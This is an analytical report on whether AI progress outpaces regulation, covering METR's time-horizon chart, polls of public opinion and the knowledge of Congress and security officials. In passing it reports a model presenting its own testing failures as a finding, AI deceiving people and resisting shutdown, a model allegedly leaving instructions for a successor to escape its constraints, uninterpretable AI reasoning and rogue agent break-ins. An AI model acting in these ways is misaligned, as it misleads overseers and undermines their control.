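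The horizons changed much more. If METR's timings were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because an average of successes alone leaves out people who would have needed longer. METR suspects that its horizons are instead too long, because its contractors are new to each task and probably need more time than a professional who already knows the project.

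Such errors can leave the growth rate unchanged, because multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it moves the date on which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months. Even a tenfold error would move it by only about a year. For a law that takes two years to pass, the doubling time matters more than the exact horizon today.

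An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If so, an ordinary expert would take longer on those tasks than METR recorded, and METR would have underestimated both the newest models' horizons and how fast they were growing.

It is also unclear whether each doubling is an equal advance. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a more flexible curve. For AI, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a concrete example of Lewis's complaint that AI capability has no agreed unit. But it does not clearly favour the sceptics, because GPT-4 was near the start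 of the easy stretch in 2023 and the leading models were past it by early 2025, so the later doublings may represent larger advances than the earlier ones.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that the straight line is almost built into the method. If the fitted curve has a fixed shape and each new model solves a few more tasks, the horizon will rise by roughly a constant factor each time. METR also tends to add models that it expects to beat the previous best. This weakens the case that growth is exactly exponential, but whichever curve was used, the horizon would stop rising if new models stopped solving additional tasks.

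The data are a weaker guide to the future. METR found that an exponential fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It rejected an S-shaped curve because it saw no sign of a slowdown, but acknowledged that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reports that four reasonable models fit the enlarged test's results about equally well but give very different forecasts. Anyone who extends the line needs a reason from outside the chart to think that growth will continue.

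### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear measure of success, and nearly all involve software. But most jobs depend on prior knowledge, other people and standards that no program can score. METR compares its human times with those of a new hire or a freelancer. It also found that models did worse on messier tasks.

It has also looked at other kinds of work and found similar exponential trends, but with very different horizons. That seems to support the general trend. The critic published in Transformer replied that the other tests have the same flaws, because annotators guessed how long many of the tasks take humans and AI companies train their models to do well on all of the tests. If so, the agreement between the charts is weaker evidence than it seems.

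Reliability is a further limit. METR's best-known figure is the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time, and few employers would keep someone who failed at half of all assignments. METR also reports an 80% horizon, but has explained that it is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because both come from the same fitted curve. If a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two, the shape of the curve forces its 20% horizon to be 50 hours. If the model then improved only at very long tasks, the curve would become flatter, and the 80% horizon could fall even though the model had got no worse at anything. METR does not report a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

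Models are weakest where feedback is slow or success is hard to define. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer at once. In METR's November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at judgment too. Newsroom America reports that the newest models are "borderline above the bar" at designing AI tests, whereas a year earlier METR had rated models "clearly below the bar".

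Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own office work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average.

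That was still too low to hand over any of the tasks, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every one. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newer versions did not meet the employee standard either.

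But the average leaves out some progress. A test that drops each task once AI can do it will always make AI look unready. Epoch AI removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

The strongest challenge to the chart comes from the AI companies' own data. Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 compare benchmark-based task lengths with company data for particular models. For the frontier as a whole on 1 September 2026, Naam infers an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

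A constant 133-fold gap would be about seven doublings, or a delay of roughly two years at the current pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, progress on real work will be slower, not just delayed by a fixed amount.

Caution is warranted because the 26.7 hours was converted from Epoch AI's general index of capability, not measured by METR, and a few months is a short period from which to infer a trend. Naam also discusses the objection that some workplace tasks may be impossible. This could matter a great deal at 80% success, because if a fifth of the assignments at every length were impossible, even a perfect worker could not do better than 80%. There is good evidence that AI is improving very quickly at well-defined software work, but it remains unclear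 how fast it is improving at whole jobs.

### Why people misjudge exponential growth

Even someone who accepts the chart may misjudge where the trend leads. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to project a quantity that keeps doubling as if it grew by equal steps. The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria described it in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). In one task, people saw a pollution index with yearly values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and estimated its value five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Adding the last year's rise five more times gives only 613.

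In such tasks, it was not unusual for two-thirds of people to give less than a tenth of the correct value, which here would be an answer below 2,200. Faster growth produced larger errors. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor daily experience with growing quantities improved the estimates.

The same mistake is easy to make with METR's chart. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 3.6 to 5.3 hours in about three and a half months. For Claude Opus 4.6, two and a half months later, someone who expected equal steps would have predicted 6.5 hours, and someone who expected a doubling every 131 days would have predicted 8. The confidence interval for that model, 5.3 to 66 hours, contains both predictions. Over a full year the two methods give about 11 and 37 hours, so a forecast based on equal steps is already far too low by the time the data clearly refute it.

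A forecast may be low because of the bias or because the forecaster has good reasons to expect a slowdown. Experiments can separate the two by correcting people's arithmetic and checking whether their opinions change. Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast did this in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020). They ran three studies in the United States in late March 2020, as the virus was spreading widely. In the first, participants perceived its growth as roughly linear, conservatives more so than liberals. In the other two, participants who received instructions on avoiding the bias gave higher estimates of the virus's growth than the others did, and this increased their support for social distancing.

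The instructions helped here, although explanations had not helped in 1975. One possible reason is that Lammers and colleagues needed only to raise people's estimates, whereas Wagenaar and Sagaria wanted accurate ones. The later study matters more to the argument about regulation because it links misunderstanding growth to weaker support for prevention. But it measured what people said soon after reading the instructions, and it concerned a disease they already knew was harmful. By contrast, someone who learns how fast AI task lengths double still has to decide whether longer tasks mean more danger.

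### The comparison with February 2020

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, published a widely read essay, *Something Big Is Happening*, comparing the moment to February 2020. At that time a few people were warning of a virus abroad while most carried on as normal, and within weeks daily life had changed. Shumer thought most people were dismissing AI in the same way, and he used METR's chart as evidence.

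The comparison holds for the arithmetic. The United States had confirmed fewer than 100 coronavirus cases by 1 March 2020 and more than 180,000 by the end of the month. That is about 11 doublings, or one roughly every three days, although wider testing accounts for part of the rise. Anyone who judged the threat by the case count on 1 March would have thought it was very small.

Eleven doublings of METR's time horizon would take more than three years at the November pace, so governments have far more time to react to AI than they had with the virus. But they also react to AI more slowly, and measured in doublings, lawmakers could fall further behind it than health officials fell behind the virus. If a health order takes ten days to prepare, a virus that doubles every three days doubles about three times in the meantime. A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months doubles almost seven times during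 a two-year legislative process.

Shumer's reading of the chart is less sound. The essay extends the trend to AI that works independently for days within a year and for weeks within two, but a time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can work by itself. An extra hour on METR's chart also has no fixed effect on companies or victims, whereas a fairly stable share of infections end in hospital.

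The largest difference between AI and an epidemic is what drives the growth. A virus spreads unless people stop it, because each infected person infects others. AI improves because companies keep paying for chips, electricity and researchers, and investors could stop financing them. *METR Time Horizons* expects growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for a related reason. While reinforcement learning was a small part of computing budgets, companies could increase it much faster than their total computing budgets. Once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as total spending. METR's 3.6-month doubling time suggests that the slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, though the forecast also covers 2027.

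Epidemics also slow down when the virus runs out of people to infect, so a future slowdown does not make early growth harmless. AI progress would resemble an epidemic more closely if AI took over more of the work of improving AI, since each generation would then help produce the next, as each infection does. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed suggests that this has begun, but somebody would still have to buy the chips and electricity for each new generation.

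## What polls show the public knows and wants

Polls about AI measure four things that are easy to confuse: whether people have heard of it, what they think it can do, whether it worries them and whether they want rules for it. The same person may have heard a lot about AI, fear it and want strict regulation, yet believe that it only answers questions. The argument that political pressure arrives late because few people see the growth coming starts from a premise about knowledge and draws a conclusion about worry and the wish for rules.

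### Hearing about AI and knowing what it can do

Most Americans have heard a good deal about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of largely the same people, 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. In the second survey, 76% had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI (78% in the first), and 5% nothing at all. The share who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. The public did not become more familiar with AI models over those months, even though the models improved quickly.

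Public knowledge of AI is harder to measure. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on an online survey of 2,519 adults, conducted in October 2025 for the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In the survey, 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems, which produce text, images and other content, "can only do what humans tell them to do". A further 33.3% disagreed, and 25.2% neither agreed nor disagreed.

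Some of those who agreed may have meant only that a chatbot waits for a prompt, which is usually true, while others may have meant that AI never goes beyond its instructions, which is false. But all respondents had read in a description of AI that some of it works without human supervision, so agreement might have been higher without that hint.

The same people knew a lot about AI's mistakes. About 74% agreed that a definitive answer from an AI might still be wrong, and 68% rejected the claim that an AI with internet access never makes things up. More than half had seen an AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. People seem to know more about the faults they meet in everyday use than about abilities they have never seen.

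A longer test had a similar result. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 which of 16 things AI could already do. 24% got 12 or more right, 61% got 8 to 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer. Many knew that AI could recommend films and translate correctly but could not run a successful company. Just under half knew that it could deceive people, and fewer knew that it could act to prevent its own shutdown.

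AI experts are more optimistic than the public about AI's effects on jobs and medical care. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares the two groups using 2024 Pew Research Center surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts who had written papers or given talks for AI conferences. Among the experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%.

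This gap is weak evidence that the public is ignorant, because nobody yet knows whether AI will be good for jobs, and people who work on AI have reasons to hope it will be. The LEAP forecasts are a better test of knowledge. In them, the public usually expected slower progress than experts did.

### How worried people are

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults in June how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. A year earlier the figures were 50%, 10% and 38%. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when pollsters offer one, but that in all five, more Americans had a negative view of AI than a positive one.

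Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. In a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The result was almost the same in February, before the summer's AI agent break-ins, when 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

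Poll answers about whether AI is moving too fast are weak evidence of how fast people think it is improving. Someone who badly underestimates its progress can still find it too fast, because they are comparing the pace they perceive with the pace they would like.

Questions about human extinction are especially sensitive to wording. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The poll surveyed 1,202 people, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026). But when the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could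 end humanity and don't care*). The summer's news may explain some of the difference, but people can also be concerned about a risk they consider unlikely.

### An open question about extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of threats to humanity, measures awareness of AI risk without mentioning AI. It asks people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts people as aware of the risk if their answers include AI, robots or computers, but not if they say only "technology", which is too vague.

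Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share of Americans aware of existential risk from AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. Each survey had about 300 respondents, so chance could move any one result by up to about five points. The latest rise of 10 points is therefore probably real, but its true size could be from about 3 to 17 points. The respondents came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies, so they may not be typical of the country.

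A prompted question like Quinnipiac's gives people the idea and asks them to react to it, while the open question measures whether they think of AI by themselves. The open question misses people who take the risk seriously but rank it fourth, behind nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid. It also counts people who add "robots" because they need a third answer, even if they think the chance is tiny. So the 34% doesn't measure how many people have heard of the risk or how many expect it to happen. The Observatory puts little weight on the number and more on the trend, which suggests that AI is becoming one of the first dangers people think of.

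### What rules people want

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. Among Democrats, 80% said too little, compared with 58% of Republicans. The overall figure had been 65% in the spring, but a change that small could be due to chance. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half felt that way about promoting innovation.

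Support is weaker for the strongest measures. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred a slowdown. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 66% preferred mandatory safety standards, while 21% preferred an outright ban on more powerful systems.

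Gallup found that 97% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and security, but they agreed less on who should write them. Only 54% thought the government should create the rules, and 53% thought companies should work together on a shared set. Some people must have chosen both, since the figures total more than 100%.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested these preferences with an experiment. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

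- The aim was to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation.
- The authors of the rules were governments or technology firms.
- The rules applied nationally or internationally.

Because the features varied at random, the researchers could work out how much each one affected people's choices. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. But both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs, which makes the average gap smaller. Where the aims differed, the results imply that about 60% chose safety and 40% chose innovation.

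Public control had about a quarter of that effect. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments to write the rules, Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Safety ranked first in every country, though in China the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Most polls on AI cover only the United States, where people are unusually distrustful. Stanford HAI cites a 30-country survey from 2025 in which 59% of people thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, although 52% said the products made them nervous. Many Americans want their government to do more about AI, but only 31% trusted it to regulate AI responsibly, compared with an average of 54% across the countries surveyed.

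### Mood, sponsors and costs

The Annenberg Public Policy Center could check whether these answers reflect a passing mood, because 1,241 people took both of its surveys. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.66 for how often they had used AI in the past month, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Their opinions about AI's effects were therefore about as stable as their reports of their own behaviour. The Center did not publish the correlation for the question on regulation.

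Over longer periods, politics does seem to affect the answers. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, after three years of AI progress, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was nearly unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

Sponsors can also influence results. TIME describes the AI Policy Institute as an advocate of "a more cautious path" in AI development, and the Future of Life Institute, which published Bryson Gillette's survey, has campaigned for a pause. Question format matters too. Bryson Gillette let people support or oppose each policy separately. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavily regulated development. Some must have supported both, so questions that force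 a choice are more informative.

The next table compares polls from advocates with polls from universities and news organisations. It includes a December 2025 Fox News poll of voters, described in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), and an August 2026 poll in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

| Source | Choice | More caution | Less caution |
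|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Support or oppose independent safety standards, even if they slow AI | 86% | 9% |
| Balara | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little, or too much | 68% | 8% |
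| Rutgers | Strict regulation because of risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% | 25% |
| Stanford HAI | Federal rules will not go far enough, or will go too far | 41% | 27% |

The advocates' poll is in the middle of the range, so a sponsor's influence cannot explain the overall preference for caution. Support is lower when the alternative has an attractive purpose, such as innovation. The question in the last row was about what future rules would do, and more than a third of people were unsure.

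The objection about trade-offs is harder to dismiss, because none of the six questions asks people to give up something of their own, such as a useful chatbot or part of their income. Most people in these polls accept slower AI development and competition with China, but those are drawbacks for the country as a whole. Their answers are good evidence that the public wants AI companies to bear the burden of more caution, but weaker evidence of what people would give up themselves.

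### Whether knowledge changes what people want

People who know more about AI tend to be more cautious. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 79% of those who scored high on a test of AI knowledge considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored low. Part of this link comes from the test itself, which gave points for knowing that AI can deceive people or resist shutdown, facts that are also reasons to worry. Lundgren and Tallberg used a more neutral three-question quiz, whose answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes. People who got all three right also supported regulation more strongly.

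These comparisons involve different people, who may differ in many other ways. To find out whether news of fast AI progress changes minds, researchers could give it to a random half of the participants in an experiment like the one Lammers and colleagues ran on the coronavirus.

Bryson Gillette told every respondent in its poll that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Afterwards, 64% wanted superhuman AI never to be developed, or to be developed only once developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe, compared with 57% for expert-level AI. Because all respondents were told about the short timeline, the poll can't show whether the difference came from the timeline or simply from the idea of a more powerful system. Few respondents expected such a quick transition anyway.

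### Why people know less than they worry

One possible reason is that many people use free AI models, which are often weaker than the ones subscribers get. Bryson Gillette found that people with high, moderate and low scores used AI about equally often, though 29% of the low scorers had never used it. People who often use a simple chatbot may learn little about what an agent can do. This explanation is a guess, because Bryson Gillette didn't ask whether people paid for the AI tools they used.

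A shortage of news stories is a less likely reason, since three-quarters of adults had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. The content of the coverage may matter more. High scorers relied mainly on science communicators and traditional news, while the other groups relied on social media and traditional news. However, better-informed people may choose different sources.

Distrust could also lead people to dismiss what AI companies say about their own progress. In September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to a Quinnipiac University poll. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought these companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they were trying to replace human workers. People who think this way may take a company's warning about powerful AI as advertising. But in Bryson Gillette's survey, it was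 the low scorers who trusted company executives as much as university researchers, so distrust of companies does not seem to explain why the least informed people know so little.

The best-supported explanation is that people care less about AI than about other issues. In the poll Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of the 27% who thought AI would probably cause human extinction, more than nine in ten left it out of their top two. Voters who give AI such low priority have little reason to study how fast it is improving.

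People react more strongly to local effects. Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while views on regulation and AI's future impact hardly changed.

In the November 2026 midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills that people blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress, but Transformer judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also observed that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups in favour of AI safety did well.

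Voters who cared about AI had no obvious party to vote for. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll before the election, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. The election results therefore understate how many people want rules, though they are consistent with the evidence that few voters put AI first.

### More than the details

The public is right about the general direction of AI. In autumn 2025, 75% of adults in Bryson Gillette's survey expected companies to develop expert-level AI, and 67% expected superhuman AI. But people are wrong about how fast AI is improving and how much it can do without instructions. Both matter for regulation, because the speed affects when a law has to be ready and the autonomy affects what it has to cover. In September, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more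 concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own. Voters who worry more about misuse may ask for it to be punished before they ask for limits on the systems themselves.

People want rules for AI even though they know little about it. By February 2026, about two-thirds of Americans thought the government had done too little. The premise that pressure arrives late is therefore only half right, because the demand came early but few voters ranked it high enough to punish a politician who ignored it. This gives legislators and officials a lot of freedom to act on their own view of AI, or to do nothing.

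## What members of Congress and security officials understand

In January 2026 an independent researcher used two language models to find out what each member of the US Congress thought about AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for their statements. GPT-4o then scored the statements on how seriously each member took AGI, how much they feared for humanity as a whole, and how far rivalry with China shaped their position.

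### What members have said about AGI

The search found no substantive statement from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Among the others, awareness of AGI did not follow party or ideology. The researcher named 21 members who took AGI seriously: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent.

The method measures what members say in public, which may differ from what they know. A member with no statement on record may never have thought about AGI, or may see nothing to gain from discussing it. The comparison by party also excludes these 151 members, so it covers only those who have spoken about AI.

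The list of 21 includes at least one member it shouldn't and omits others who belong on it. The statement quoted for Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, calls AI one of the century's most consequential technologies but doesn't mention AGI. The list omits Dusty Johnson of South Dakota, who told a House hearing on China in June 2025 that anybody who felt no urgency was "not paying attention". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* picked out seven members for well-informed remarks at that hearing, and only three of them are on the list.

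The researcher checked many of the quotes and some of the scores by hand and found few mistakes, but a different model or different instructions could change the result for members near the cut-off. The count of 21 is therefore rough, though even three times that number would be only about one member in nine.

### What security officials expect

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed security officials and promised them confidentiality. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks and also recruited people whom participants suggested. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed the survey, for which the institute offered $150 each. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. Respondents included former under secretaries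 and retired generals.

The officials surveyed were not typical, since 85% worked on the risks and opportunities of AI in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who consider AI important are probably overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, supported the survey and was a partner in the project.

| Question | Answers |
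|---|---|
| When will AGI arrive? | Median 2032; 80% said by 2035 |
| When will AI go on to surpass people in all domains? | Median 2038; 20 people said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; middle half of answers from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |
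| What chance of catastrophe is acceptable for the benefits of leading in AI? | 35% said below 1%, 26% said 5% or more, 24% were too uncertain to say |

The security survey's median date for AGI is 18 years earlier than the one LEAP's experts gave that spring, partly because the definitions differ. In the security survey, AGI meant human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, while LEAP's AGI must outperform a top professional at a limited cost. Still, these officials expected fast growth, so the premise that few people see it coming does not hold for officials who specialise in AI.

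The question about control is harder to interpret. "Outside human control" could mean an agent that escapes for an afternoon or a system that nobody can ever stop, which may be why the answers varied so widely. At the survey's launch, Mariami Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). But the median estimate was 33%, so at least half of them thought this probably would not happen.

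The survey reports that 61% rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. That is 34 people, because only 56 of the 111 respondents answered both questions with a figure. Of those 56, 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 in the same range, and 22 in a lower one, so fewer than half clearly thought the risk was too high.

When asked an open question about what the security community most misunderstands about AI, respondents most often named the speed of change. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Others thought leaders overestimate today's models and underestimate how hard it is to fit them into military equipment. These answers are second-hand evidence about less specialised officials, and specialists in any field tend to think their colleagues neglect it. But the respondents know those colleagues, and their complaints fit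 what is known about expertise in Congress.

### Why officials may know little

Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Congress closed it in the 1990s as part of a push for smaller government. Committees have also lost staff, and by 2024 had 33% fewer than in 1994, according to R Street Institute's *Republicans' cognitive dissonance about Congress*.

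Congress's shortage of technical expertise predates the current AI boom. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) cites a 2016 survey of senior congressional staff in which 81% considered access to nonpartisan expertise very important and 24% were very satisfied with their access. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has since filled part of the gap. Its science and technology team has grown from 49 people in 2019 to more than 100. GAO counts over 90 technical consultations for Congress in 2024, or about one for every six members.

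Companies and outside groups supply much of the rest of what Congress learns about AI. Transformer describes company briefings as filling the gap in expertise, and several organisations pay for fellows with technical training to work in members' offices. Critics object that some of these fellowships have links to the technology industry. Google and Meta together spent $42.5 million on lobbying in 2025, on all subjects, which is close to the annual cost of the Office of Technology Assessment, about $45 million in today's money. A company briefing may be accurate, since the companies know their models best, but an office without technical staff cannot check it.

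The workload makes it harder for members of Congress to understand AI. Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill* counted 1,346 AI bills introduced by legislators in 48 states in 2026 by June. By its count, members of Congress had introduced 145 by February and passed one. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff, told Transformer that staff often arrive knowing only that their boss wants "to do something on AI".

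The research firm Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, and 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*. The question covered any topic, not AI policy in particular. About 60% used AI every day, a far higher share than among the public, and daily use was more common among Republicans (69%) than Democrats (57%). But frequent use may teach officials as little about where AI is heading as it seems to teach the public.

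One proposed remedy is a new advisory office. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill, would establish a Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that a modern version of the old office would cost about $100 million a year.

### From the April roundtable to the September hearing

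On 16 April 2026, members of a House Oversight subcommittee discussed AI with company executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a wide range of concerns. One member worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, another about AI-made pornography, and another about AI that might refuse a military order on moral grounds. Burlison compared an automated factory to Star Trek and asked how districts could attract AI firms.

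Some members already feared much worse. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would act in time and imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire".

After the summer's AI agent break-ins, members of Congress began to demand answers from particular companies. In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). OpenAI received 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints (Stanciuc, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, 2026). House Democrats were in the minority and could not compel testimony. In September, senators from both parties also demanded information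 (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September (Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs, *Rogue AI*, 2026). The questions were more precise than in April. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how soon AI systems would communicate in a form that people could not clearly interpret. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in such a form the year before (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave about a 50% chance that companies would automate all AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026).

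OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend the public hearing, where senators could question independent witnesses. But the company was making its case to lawmakers in private. It had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties, its spokesperson said in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

The contrast between April and September is only weak evidence that Congress had learned a lot, because different members took part and the September hearing had a narrower subject. Members had also already asked about loss of control and automated AI research at the June 2025 hearing, a year before the break-ins. The incidents probably made more members feel the issue was urgent, and did less to teach them anything new.

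### Whether understanding leads to regulation

If the argument for early regulation is right, officials who see AGI coming will probably want rules. The January list allows a small test of this, because the researcher also noted what worried each of the 21 members on it. The table below groups Sanders with the Democrats, and its first column includes members with only some concern about safety.

| | Concerned about safety | Mainly concerned about losing to China |
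|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 10 | 1 |
| Republicans | 4 | 6 |

Members who took AGI seriously were divided almost equally between the parties, though the exact split means little because there were so few of them and the labels depend on one researcher's judgment. These members drew different conclusions, and expecting and fearing AGI did not always make them want to slow it down. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, thought humankind might have been better off without AI, yet saw no choice but to race for it.

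This position is consistent, because the more powerful AGI is likely to be, the worse it would be to lose control of it or to let a rival have it first. A better understanding of AI's trajectory strengthens both worries but cannot settle which should come first, because that depends on whether China would hold back, how much a given rule would slow American companies, and how dangerous it would be to fall behind.

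Senators disagreed in September about whether China would restrict AI if the United States did. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, also worried that limits would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not impose similar ones. Gallego replied that the Chinese government, which tightly restricts the internet, was unlikely to let rogue agents loose in its economy. In 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, had asked whether a loss of control in any country, including the United States, could create an AI that the whole world would have to face. If so, Americans have an interest in China's safety rules as well as their own.

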